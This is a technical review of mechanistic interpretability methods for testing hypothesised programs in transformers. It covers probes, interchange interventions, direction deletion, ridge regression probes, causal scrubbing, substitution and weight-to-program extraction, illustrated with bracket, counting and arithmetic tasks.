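Darade and Thorat tested the formula `⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B`, carried out step by step, as their candidate program. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the steps give 16, 15.94, 15 and 15. They trained three transformers from different starting weights, each with 10 layers, 12 heads and a width of 384, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base outside the training data.

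The prompt lists the digits of *N*, then *B*, then *D*, and the network writes the answer as two decimal digits. The position that holds *D* comes after *N* and *B*, so it can read both. In the probes, `B^D` was most readable at this position after layer 0 (the first layer), and the quotient and its rounded-down value were most readable there after layer 2. The answer was most readable late in the network, at the position that produces the second digit. This sequence matches the formula, but it does not establish that the *D* position does the division and the answer positions read the result from it.

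To test this, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the answer positions to the *D* position at selected layers.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

The answer positions depend mostly on information they receive early, especially in layer 1. This doesn't settle whether they use the quotient, because the quotient was already quite readable at the *D* position by then. Blocking a connection can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

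The decisive experiment was an interchange intervention. At every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the *D* position with those from a donor prompt, and changed nothing else. Suppose the prompt is 255, 16, 1, whose answer is 15, and the donor differs only in having *N* = 100. The donor's quotient is 6.25, so if the answer positions read the quotient from the *D* position, the answer should change to 6. Donors that differed only in *N* or only in *B* never changed the answer, while donors that differed only in *D* changed it to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases.

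The answer positions therefore take *D* from this location, but not `B^D` or the quotient. The donors with a different *D* show that the intervention works, which makes the two null results much more convincing. The swap replaced all of the keys and values, so it did not depend on the probe having found the right directions.

Another position could still have passed on the quotient. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. The sets they found kept about a fifth of the candidate connections, counted layer by layer, and still reached 93.40% accuracy. In all three networks, *N*, *B* and *D* travelled to the answer positions mostly by separate routes. The search was greedy, so other sufficient circuits may exist, and nobody has worked out what the answer positions do with the three inputs. They may well divide *N* by `B^D`. The experiment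 rules out a program that does the arithmetic at the *D* position and passes on the result, but not one that gathers the inputs before doing the arithmetic.

The *D* position holds a quotient that nothing reads from it, partly because these quantities were substantially readable before training. Darade and Thorat also point out that a transformer applies the same feed-forward weights at every position, so arithmetic that is useful at the answer positions may run elsewhere as a side effect. RASP programs have the same property, since an elementwise map computes a value at every position even if a later selector reads only one of them.

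### Removing the directions a probe found

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* tests the probed variables by removing them instead of swapping them. The networks have two layers with one head each and a width of 16, 32 or 64, and the main task has 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Accuracy was 98.2% to 100% on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the opening bracket they match. The researchers probed for the depth, the last bracket still open (the top of the stack), and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

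In the network of width 64, a probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. The depth probe had an R² of 0.44, and the distance probe had an R² of −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average. The distance probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distances, so it recovered some of the ordering, but the researchers' description of distance as "strongly decodable" is generous. Probes predicted depth better in four networks trained on harder versions of the task, with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89.

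The researchers then took the directions that a probe reads from and deleted them from the residual stream. The residual vector `h` becomes `h' = h − U Uᵀ h`, where the columns of `U` are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the change in accuracy for the distance probe in the network of width 64.

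| Directions removed | From the probe | At random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing eight random directions cut accuracy by about half, while removing eight of the probe's directions barely changed it. Removing the depth directions had no effect on the harder tasks either. The random comparison shows that the output is sensitive to deletions of this size.

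Blocking attention had the opposite result. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head put at least 98% of its attention on the last open bracket. On the harder tasks, blocking that connection lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. The researchers also changed the type of an opening bracket and then restored the original activations one stage at a time. Restoring them before the second attention layer recovered none of the correct answers, and restoring them after it recovered all. As the researchers note, the full recovery is automatic because the restored state determines everything that follows, so the informative result is that restoring activations before that layer recovered no correct answers.

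These results support the stack-like program, whose selector picks the last open bracket. They are weaker evidence about depth and distance than the paper's main text suggests. The probes read the output of the last layer, after both heads have acted. If the researchers deleted the directions there too, as their description implies, the test shows only that the final readout doesn't need depth or distance. A program would use depth earlier, to work out which bracket is still open. In a more direct test, reported in an appendix, the researchers deleted the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second head. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the directions help determine where the head attends. This test had no random comparison, and 32 dimensions are half of the space, so the second figure is hard to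 interpret.

The results for the top of the stack are a more direct reason to distrust the deletions. Deleting its probe direction from the residual stream did far less damage than blocking the attention connection. But the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the type of the open bracket has to pass through it. The network certainly uses this variable, so the deletion must have missed some of the directions that carry it. The deletions for depth and distance may also have missed some directions.

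The researchers also trained the same architecture to make a verb agree with its subject when other nouns stand between them. In three of four networks, blocking the second layer's attention from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth network had a second route that carried the subject's number through its first layer, so accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both layers. If they had trained only that network and blocked only one layer, they might have concluded that it didn't need the connection.

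### Why a regression probe can point the wrong way

The harmlessness of a probe's directions may come from the way the tester fitted the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out when this happens for linear regression. They describe the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently in the linear sense. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If `z` is the activation's coordinate along one direction, `f` is the target variable (both with their averages subtracted) and `n` is the number of examples, the probe's weight `w` minimizes `Σ (w z − f)² + λ w²`. The solution is

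`w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)`.

The penalty `λ` discourages large weights. Regression is called ridge regression when `λ` is positive and ordinary least squares when `λ = 0`. Even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically about `σ_z σ_f / √n`, where `σ_z` and `σ_f` are the standard deviations of the direction and the target, and `n` is the sample size. Ordinary least squares divides this covariance by `σ_z²`, giving a weight of about `σ_f / (σ_z √n)`, which grows without limit as `σ_z` shrinks.

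The effect appears in a made-up case with 10,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, one direction that the network uses and one that it ignores.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, `λ` = 0 | Weight, `λ` = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| ignored | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

The probe with `λ` = 0 still decodes well, because the ignored direction contributes only about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to a typical prediction. But its weight vector points almost entirely along the ignored direction, so a swap along the weight vector barely changes the coordinate along the used direction. If source and base differ by 4 along the used direction, the swap moves that coordinate by only 0.0025, and the output stays the same. With the penalty, the weight vector points along the used direction and the swap works.

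Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a four-layer transformer of width 64, trained on a three-state hidden Markov model, where the target is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. The other was Llama-2-7B, where the target is a person's year of birth and the output is the decade the model predicts. They fitted probes with different penalties and kept the one whose interventions came closest to the correct outcome. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses directions by their effect on the output.

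| Network | Directions from | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the directions | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small transformer | least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | ridge, `λ` = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | ridge, `λ` = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
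| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On both networks, the probe that decoded best was useless for interventions. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe decoded worse but moved the output nearly as well as DAS did, even though it used intervention data only to choose `λ`.

Testing on new data doesn't reliably identify probes that fail under intervention. It would have helped on Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out people while the ridge probe's barely changed. On the small transformer, however, the least-squares probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet intervening with it had no effect. In the main experiment on that network, Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise cannot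 be the cause there. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. They leave open where that direction's covariance with the target came from.

They also tested whether the ignored directions have an effect in combination. In Llama-2-7B, DAS searched among the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no direction that changed the output. Ridge regression also doesn't simply pick the direction with the most variance. The ridge probe for Llama-2-7B put little weight on the top component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the probe's own direction.

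Ridge regression only partly fixes the problem. As `λ` grows, decoding gets steadily worse, while the interventions improve up to a point and then get worse. The tester therefore has to choose `λ` by intervening. On the small transformer, choosing it by decoding accuracy would have selected least squares. Even the best directions only halved the error on Llama-2-7B. The theory covers regression on numbers, so it applies to a variable such as `length` but not directly to classifiers.

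The size of the ridge penalty may matter in the bracket experiments. The depth probe used a penalty of 1 on what were probably tens of thousands of positions, so `λ/n` would be under 0.0001, which is almost no penalty. The researchers tried penalties up to 1,000 to see whether decoding improved, but they don't report deletions with those probes. Such deletions might make depth look more useful.

For classifiers, there is similar evidence but no matching theory. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by importance to the model. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed the model's output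 in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

### Rival algorithms in a pretrained model

Intervention tests are most useful when there are several candidate programs, since a probe can read a variable from the wrong candidate as well as one from the right candidate. Dai and colleagues faced this problem with language models that predict the next symbol of a hidden Markov model. They first compared the predictions of 12 language models with those of known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models. This ruled out Baum–Welch, which repeatedly refits the hidden Markov model's parameters, because it was already accurate on short inputs where the language models were not. Three families remained: linear n-gram methods, which use weighted sums over the last *n* symbols; non-linear n-gram methods, which predict from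 the exact combination of the last *n* symbols; and spectral methods, which work from counts of symbol pairs and triples.

They then looked for the internal quantities of these algorithms in Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a width of 2,048. Their probe uses only the directions with the greatest variance (eight in the main comparisons), so it largely avoids the problem that Emneby and colleagues describe.

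For the interventions, they took 1,024 pairs of sequences that led to different most likely values of a candidate's internal state. They ran the model on one sequence and used activations from the other to replace the whole residual vector at one position, replace only its components along the eight directions, or make the smallest change that would give the probe the same output as on the other sequence. A change succeeded if the model's top prediction then matched the one implied by the candidate's new state.

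The results depended on the process. Where hidden states change quickly and each symbol nearly reveals the current state, changing the bigram value moved the output almost as well as changing the exact state probabilities. But a bigram predictor is close to optimal there, so the candidates make similar predictions and a successful intervention does not show which one the model uses. The candidates differ where states change slowly and symbols are noisy. There, a probe can read the bigram value, but changing it does not move the output. Changing the linear n-gram value with *n* = 4 had a stronger effect than changing the bigram or spectral values. Consistent with this, the model's predictions matched the linear n-gram by position 64 but differed from those of the other two candidates up to position 4,096.

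In the slow setting, the exact state probabilities were readable in the first three layers, but even replacing the whole vector did not change the output. Choosing different directions to edit would not have helped, because the intervention already replaced everything at that position. The model could still be using the information at other positions. When Dai and colleagues overwrote only the position just before the current one, the prediction hardly changed, but when they overwrote the previous four to six positions together, it often switched, particularly in later layers and with noisy symbols. The model seems to spread the relevant history over several positions, so changing only one can miss it.

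Successful interventions in late layers also need careful interpretation. In those layers, the residual stream already points mostly towards valid output symbols, which Dai and colleagues say partly explains why the interventions work. Replacing a late vector may transfer the finished prediction instead of the hidden-state probabilities used to compute it.

In another model, OLMo-2-1B, probes read the state probabilities well, but every intervention failed, including replacing the whole vector. Dai and colleagues treat this as another case of readable but unused information. The failures may instead reflect poor task performance. The OLMo models did worst on the task, and an intervention counts as successful only if the output matches the candidate program's prediction. A model that rarely matches those predictions in an ordinary run will fail this test even if the intervention transfers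 everything. Reporting how often the model agrees with the candidate without intervention would separate the two explanations.

### Which explanations each design excludes

The four studies change different amounts of the network, and this determines which explanations of a disagreement remain.

| Study | Wrong direction | Redundant copies | Unused information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darade and Thorat, quotient | excluded for the tested connection | unlikely, from the circuit search | best explanation for that connection |
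| *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, depth and distance | open | open | possible for the final readout, doubtful for attention |
| Emneby and colleagues, state probabilities and birth year | the actual cause | excluded, since another direction at the same place works | excluded |
| Dai and colleagues, early layers | excluded at the tested position | likely, at other positions | open |

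Probes and interventions agreed when the tester changed a value before later layers used it, and either changed the whole value or chose which directions to change by their effect. Timing matters because a probe can still read a value after the network has stopped using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the parts of the image representation that contained objects altered the count, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same places, but changing them had no effect, apparently because attention no longer moved the information to the place that produces the answer. The middle-layer result is also a reason not to reject a program just because a linear probe fails.

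### What a null intervention leaves open

An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is evidence only if it could have changed it. In the reversing program, suppose a probe reads `opp` at position 0 after layer 1. The tester swaps the value along the probe's direction, with "abcde" as the base and "xyz" as the source, and the first output stays "e" instead of becoming "c". Before rejecting the program, the tester can take these steps:

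1. Swap the whole residual vector at that position. If the first output becomes "c", something in the vector does set the reading position, and the probe's direction was the problem. Ridge regression with `λ` chosen by intervention, or DAS, may find a better one.
2. If the output is still "e", make the swap at several layers at once, in case a later layer recomputes the value or an earlier one has already passed it on.
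3. Change something at the same place that should matter under any reasonable program, as Darade and Thorat did with *D*. If that has no effect either, the intervention may be faulty.

Even when every swap gives "e", the tester has tried only some of the inputs. If none of 1,000 independently drawn swaps changes the output, the true rate of swaps that change it could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). To claim that a variable has no effect, the tester should decide in advance how large an effect would count as negligible and then show that the true effect is smaller.

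*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that mentions candidate answers while it reasons. The researchers swapped the internal state that determines which candidate the model mentions next. The next mention changed in most cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5% of swapped runs and 0.3% of runs without a swap. They did not conclude that the final answer was insensitive to the swapped state, because they had not set a bound beforehand on how small an effect would count as insensitivity. They also drew no conclusion from a separate steering experiment, which failed a check on the apparatus.

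## Testing a whole program by resampling and substitution

A program can closely match the network on each variable and still fail as a whole. If each step of a four-step program disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the complete program could disagree on up to 20%. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires evidence about the steps in combination as well as individually. This evidence can come from causal scrubbing, which replaces the network's activations with activations from other inputs that the program treats as equivalent, or from substitution, which replaces them with the program's own values.

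### Causal scrubbing step by step

Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. The tester writes the network's computation and the program as two graphs, then maps each program node to a network node. The network's graph ends in the loss, which is higher for worse answers.

This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. If a network node holds a program variable, its activation may come from any input on which that variable has the same value. If the program leaves a node out, its activation may come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in one run:

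1. Draw a reference input at random. It supplies the correct answer for scoring.
2. Start at the output. For each node that feeds into it and holds a program variable, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on that variable.
3. For the nodes that feed into it and have no place in the program, draw one random input and take all their activations from it.
4. Go to each node from step 2 and repeat steps 2 and 3 there, with its newly drawn input as the reference, until reaching the start of the network.
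5. Compute forwards from this mixture of inputs and record the loss. Repeat for many references and average.

A node that feeds two later nodes gets a separate source for each route. The score is the share of performance that survives:

`recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network)`

`L_random` is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so a score of 0 is no better than shuffling.

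Researchers often test whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood objects that this tests whether the network can do without the component, when the claim is only that the component carries no relevant information about the input. Resampling can also be a harder test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validated its circuits by replacing activations with averages, and early results suggested that resampling only the supposedly irrelevant parts was much harder to pass.

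### Which swaps the reversing program allows

Take "abcde" as the reference and consider only the first output, "e".

| Activation | Program's value on "abcde" | Allowed source | Forbidden source |
|---|---|---|---|
| first head's output, position 0 | 0.2 | "vwxyz" | "xyz" (1/3) |
| second head's query, position 0 | `opp` = 4 | "vwxyz" | "xyz" (2) |
| second head's key, position 4 | index 4 | any string of five or more letters | none |
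| second head's value, position 4 | "e" | "tuvwefg" | "vwxyz" ("z") |
| second head's output, position 0 | "e" | "xye" | "xyz" ("z") |

The three-letter string "xye" is an allowed source in the last row because the head has already copied the letter, so the length no longer matters. One scrubbed run might combine the query from "vwxyz" with the value from "tuvwefg". A network that follows the program should still answer "e", although it never processes "abcde" itself. If its query also depended on the first letter, the "v" could change the answer.

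Causal scrubbing would not catch a network that finds the length by reading the last index. In the averaging program, the value that the first head reads at position 4 is an indicator equal to 0. Every allowed source for that value is position 4 of another string, where the index is also 4, so the swap changes nothing. To distinguish the two programs, the tester must also allow swaps between positions where the indicator has the same value. The indicator is also 0 at position 1, so under the averaging program the value at position 4 can come from there. The other network would then read 1 as the last index and output "b".

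As with interchange interventions, a test on five-letter strings alone would also pass a network that uses the shortcut `opp = 4 - indices`.

### The bracket checker

Redwood's main test on an algorithmic task used a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. In the hypothesized program, which is close to RASP, a first-layer head computes `p` at each position, the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string, by averaging an indicator for "(". A string is balanced if `p` is 0.5 at the first bracket and never exceeds 0.5. In "())(", `p` is 0.5 at the first bracket but 1 at the last, so the string is unbalanced.

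According to the hypothesis, two "count heads" carry the result of the first check to the position where the network answers, and a "depth head" carries the result of the second. The researchers tested successive versions of the hypothesis on random strings, 26% of which were balanced.

| Version of the hypothesis | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| network unchanged | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
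| outputs shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| A: count heads check for equal numbers, depth head checks depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: as B, plus where the count heads get their inputs | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D: as C, plus how the first-layer head encodes `p` | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| E: as B, plus a separate depth check at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
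| F: as E, with `p` adjusted to the first-layer head's real attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| G: as E, with separate sources for three components at each position | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| H: as E, with one source for those three components and a random one for the rest | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| D and F together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Version A's count check is incomplete, but this is apparent only when A is compared with B, which halved the loss on balanced strings. Version E does worse because the depth head reports a failure if any position fails, so one misleading source among as many as 40 can flip the answer. Version F recovers some of the lost performance by correcting the selector to include the attention that the trained head also gives to positions before its own.

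Version G is more specific than E, so it should be harder to satisfy, yet it scores higher because mixing activations from several inputs at each position dilutes the stray evidence that caused errors in the depth head. The researchers did not accept this as a real improvement and suggested letting an adversary choose the most damaging of the swaps that a hypothesis permits.

The scale can also give weak hypotheses high scores. A model that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of balance has a loss of about 0.57, or 87% of the loss recovered. The combined hypothesis recovers only 72%. A member of the team defended it, arguing that the scrubbed network is overconfident and that rescaling its probabilities would probably beat the constant guess. The scrubbed network's accuracy of 82% does beat the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". One of the method's creators later admitted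 to being confused about what such percentages mean, so comparisons with baselines and rival hypotheses are more informative than a score alone.

### Later uses

The bracket result comes from a single small network, and the team stopped working on interpretability some months later, partly because its explanations scored so poorly. Others have since used the method on small models with more success. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. They hypothesized that the network starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer after the first. The head in layer 3, for example, should write the node two steps above the goal, so the test may replace its output with the output it produces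 on any other tree that has the same node in that position.

Scrubbing each head in this way recovered close to 100% of performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the first four heads did, but scrubbing the last two made the network confidently wrong. The program therefore describes those two heads only on the shorter paths. The experiment scrubbed one head at a time, so it gives less evidence about how errors combine than the bracket experiment does.

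Later work on path patching relaxed the method by dropping the requirement to explain every node, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. The search algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tests only whether each connection matters, not what information it carries. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns claims about circuits into formal statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. These methods can be used on larger models, but they no longer test a program's intermediate values.

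### Substituting the program's own values

Causal scrubbing only ever uses activations that the network itself produced. Substitution asks whether the program's exact result would serve in their place.

To substitute a selector, the tester overwrites the head's attention pattern with the selector's target pattern and runs the rest of the network. Suppose the reversing network reads the last index and the tester gives its first head the uniform pattern of the averaging program. On "abcde", the head now returns 2, the average of the indices 0 to 4, instead of 4. Position 0 then reads from position 2, and the output begins "cba" instead of "edc". A network that runs the averaging program would still output "edcba", so this substitution distinguishes two programs that ordinary scrubbing does not.

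A substitution can also fail because of a small difference in scale, as in the variant of the counting program whose head always gives the start token a third more weight than each copy of the letter. With four copies, the start token gets 0.25 instead of the program's 0.2. If the tester inserts the program's exact pattern, the feed-forward layer receives 0.2, which is closest to the 0.21 it has learned to map to a count of 5. The network then counts five copies instead of four, although it computes the count from the same positions as the program and in nearly the same way. Causal scrubbing would not detect this difference because it swaps only between inputs with equal counts.

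To substitute a variable, the tester must translate the program's values into activations. For `opp` = 4, the tester could use the average activation, in the directions aligned with `opp`, over all cases where `opp` is 4. The rest of the vector should stay unchanged, as in an interchange intervention on `opp`.

Palumbo and colleagues distinguish two versions of this test. In one, the tester replaces a single step by reading `length` from the network's activations, letting the program compute `opp`, and writing the translated result back. In the other, the program computes everything up to `opp` from the input string, and the network does the rest. The second version exposes errors that build up over several steps. Both versions measure how often the final answer differs from the network's original answer, so the test inputs need no labels. Both also require the program's intermediate values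 to match those read from the network, and give a confidence interval for each error rate.

Their main case is a two-block transformer that classifies whether a formula of ten clauses can be satisfied by some assignment of true and false to its five variables. In the program they extracted, the first block parses the clauses and the second tries the possible assignments.

Redwood combined the two methods. In version D of the bracket hypothesis, they rebuilt the first-layer head's output from `p` alone and swapped the remainder freely between inputs. The score stayed at 88%, so the count heads seem to depend on little beyond `p`. They also tested a two-layer language model on induction, which means predicting that "B" will follow "A" if it did earlier in the text. A simple hypothesis recovered 35% of performance, and this rose to 86% after several changes. One change treated three heads as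 if each position attended only to itself. Extraction methods automate many substitutions of this kind.

### Errors that cancel

Because causal scrubbing compares average losses, a false hypothesis can pass if the swaps help on some inputs as much as they hurt on others. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example in which the right answer is 1 if two input bits differ and 0 otherwise. The network returns the first bit, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. The hypothesis claims that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and redraws the first at random, so the output is still wrong half of the time and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

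The same can happen in a network that does much better than chance. In another example, the network adds up a list of numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high. The last number is 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that it doesn't affect the output. Redrawing that number makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 2 in half and 4 in a quarter, so the average error is still 2.

Comparing the loss on each input exposes both cases. One objection is that this also penalizes an explanation for leaving out random noise that doesn't affect average performance. Cancellation is a small worry for networks trained on reversing or counting, because swaps can hardly improve a network that is already right on 99.9% of inputs. In a separate test with a perfectly accurate adder, the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the order of addition wrong.

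### Activations the network never meets

Resampling may give the model a combination of activations that no single input produces, even when each activation comes from a real input. In version E of the bracket hypothesis, for example, the depth head reads up to 40 positions, each from a different string. Substitution can move the model further from normal conditions, because an averaged activation or an attention weight of exactly zero may never occur in an ordinary run.

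Unfamiliar activations can make a wrong program pass, or make a correct one fail because later layers never learned to handle them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, cites earlier evidence that replacing part of an activation can change behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. It also notes that results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, which researchers often leave unstated.

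Deliberately wrong substitutions help to interpret the result. If writing the translation of `opp` = 4 into "abcde" leaves the answer at "e", writing the translation of 2 should change it to "c". If it doesn't, the first result is not evidence about `opp`. If even the correct value changes the answer, the tester can add a random change of the same size to the same activation. An equally large drop in accuracy would suggest that the network is sensitive to any disturbance there.

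### Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

When an interchange intervention uses "xyz" as the source, the predicted answer changes to "c". Causal scrubbing never makes that swap, because it makes only swaps that should leave the program's values unchanged. It therefore tests whether the network's output depends on anything the program ignores, including every component the program leaves out. Testers usually measure interchange intervention accuracy with those components left at their base values.

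*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest standard, causal scrubbing as the most permissive, and a method that checks each step only one step ahead as intermediate. The ranking holds for some hypotheses. For example, suppose someone claims that the vector at position 0 after layer 1 of the reversing network holds the entire string. Different strings always give this variable different values, so causal scrubbing can make no informative swap and the claim passes. Copying the vector from the run on "xyz" into the run on "abcde" refutes it. If the claim were true, the first output would be "z", but a network running the reversing program outputs "c".

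Other cases contradict the ranking. The second head gets both a query and a value from the vector at position 0, and causal scrubbing can take the two from different strings. Swapping the vector once takes both from the same string, so it could miss a network that works only when they match in this way. Causal scrubbing needs more computation, though, since the number of routes through a network can grow exponentially with its depth. For this reason, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses.

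Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange interventions and causal scrubbing compare final outputs without directly checking that the network's intermediate values equal the program's. Interchange interventions don't include a translation from program values into activations, and causal scrubbing doesn't include one from activations into program values. To check whether `opp` is 4 at position 0, a tester still has to decode it from the activations, with a probe for example, as well as swap it.

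## Extracting a program from the weights and comparing it with the candidate

All the tests so far begin with a program that someone has written down. In extraction, the tester instead turns the network's weights into a program, shortens it, and checks whether the result resembles the candidate. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did this for small causal transformers in the style of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Unlike tests of a given candidate, extraction can find a program that nobody had proposed.

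### Rewriting the network as a program

Their target language, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), keeps `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise maps. But its selectors hold scores instead of true/false values, and `aggregate` puts the scores through softmax before averaging, so it can express the graded attention of real heads. A program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which are one-hot vectors: in a three-letter alphabet, "b" is [0,1,0]. The score that position *i* gives to position *s* is

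`score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)`

where `q` and `k` are variables and `A` is a matrix written into the program. If `A` is the identity matrix, the score is 1 where the two one-hot vectors agree and 0 elsewhere, which is RASP's equality selector. A further operation, `project`, uses a matrix to turn a variable into a score for each possible next token.

The rewriting works by multiplying out sums. Before the first layer, the residual vector at a position is `E token + P pos`, where the matrices `E` and `P` hold the learned vectors for tokens and positions. A head with query matrix `Q` and key matrix `K` computes the score

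`(E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ Qᵀ K (E token(s) + P pos(s))`.

This product has four terms, one for each pairing of token or position in the query with token or position in the key. Each term becomes a selector with its own matrix, such as `Eᵀ Qᵀ K E` for tokens against tokens. The rows and columns of that matrix stand for tokens, so a reader can see which tokens attend to which, regardless of the network's width.

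The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of `token` and an average of `pos`, and these become new variables for later layers. Each variable therefore stands for one route through the network, so the tester doesn't have to search for an alignment. Huang and colleagues prove that the complete program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if layer normalization is linear.

The complete program gets very long as layers are added. If *v* variables are available to a layer, each of its heads needs *v*² selectors and *v* aggregates, and adds *v* new variables. Splitting the feed-forward layer into a separate map for each variable then doubles the total number of variables. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so 2 variables become 20,000 after four layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer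 network with four heads gave a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network gave one of 16,201,616 lines.

### Making layer normalization linear

GPT-2 normalizes the residual vector before each attention and feed-forward layer:

`norm(x) = γ (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β`,

where `γ` and `β` are learned. The division by the standard deviation is the obstacle. It depends on everything in the vector at once, so the token part and the position part no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace it with a constant, which gives `γ' (x − mean(x)) + β`, and they can then absorb the constant into the surrounding matrices.

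Earlier work had shown that replacing the standard deviations with constants causes little loss in fine-tuned language models. Huang and colleagues trained the constants to keep the network's outputs close to the original ones, and left its other weights unchanged. They count the assumption as holding if some version of the network with constants still matches the original on at least 90% of inputs.

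This step may fail for some legitimate algorithms. In Wen and colleagues' construction for brackets, normalization removes a difference in scale that grows with the length of the string. A constant cannot do that, so a network that worked this way would probably violate the assumption.

### Pruning by causal intervention

To find out which lines matter, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces whatever passes along the connection with a constant vector, the same for every input and every position. Gradient descent learns the gates and the constants together by minimizing

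`KL(network ‖ pruned network) + λ × (expected number of open gates)`.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. A larger `λ` gives a shorter program and a worse match, so they tried many values and kept the shortest program that passed.

Writing out 16 million lines before pruning would be impractical, so the pruning starts with connections between whole components, each of which covers many lines of the program. It then splits the surviving connections into separate routes and prunes those, and finally prunes the individual query–key pairs inside each head.

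Trained replacements are a more lenient test than causal scrubbing's random ones, because training picks the replacement that does the least damage. The method also doesn't show that the deleted parts were unused. If two heads did the same job, pruning could remove either one, and the remaining program would have one line where the network had two heads.

### Replacing matrices with simple operations

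After pruning, the program still contains learned matrices. Huang and colleagues try to replace each one with an entry from a small library. The library includes the identity matrix, written "k==q"; a shifted identity, "k==q-1", which selects the position just before the current one; and matrices that always select the start token. They multiply these by 10,000 so that softmax puts nearly all its weight on the selected positions. They keep a replacement if match accuracy stays above 95% of what it was just after pruning. If nothing in the library fits, they push the matrix's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers, and leave it for a person to interpret.

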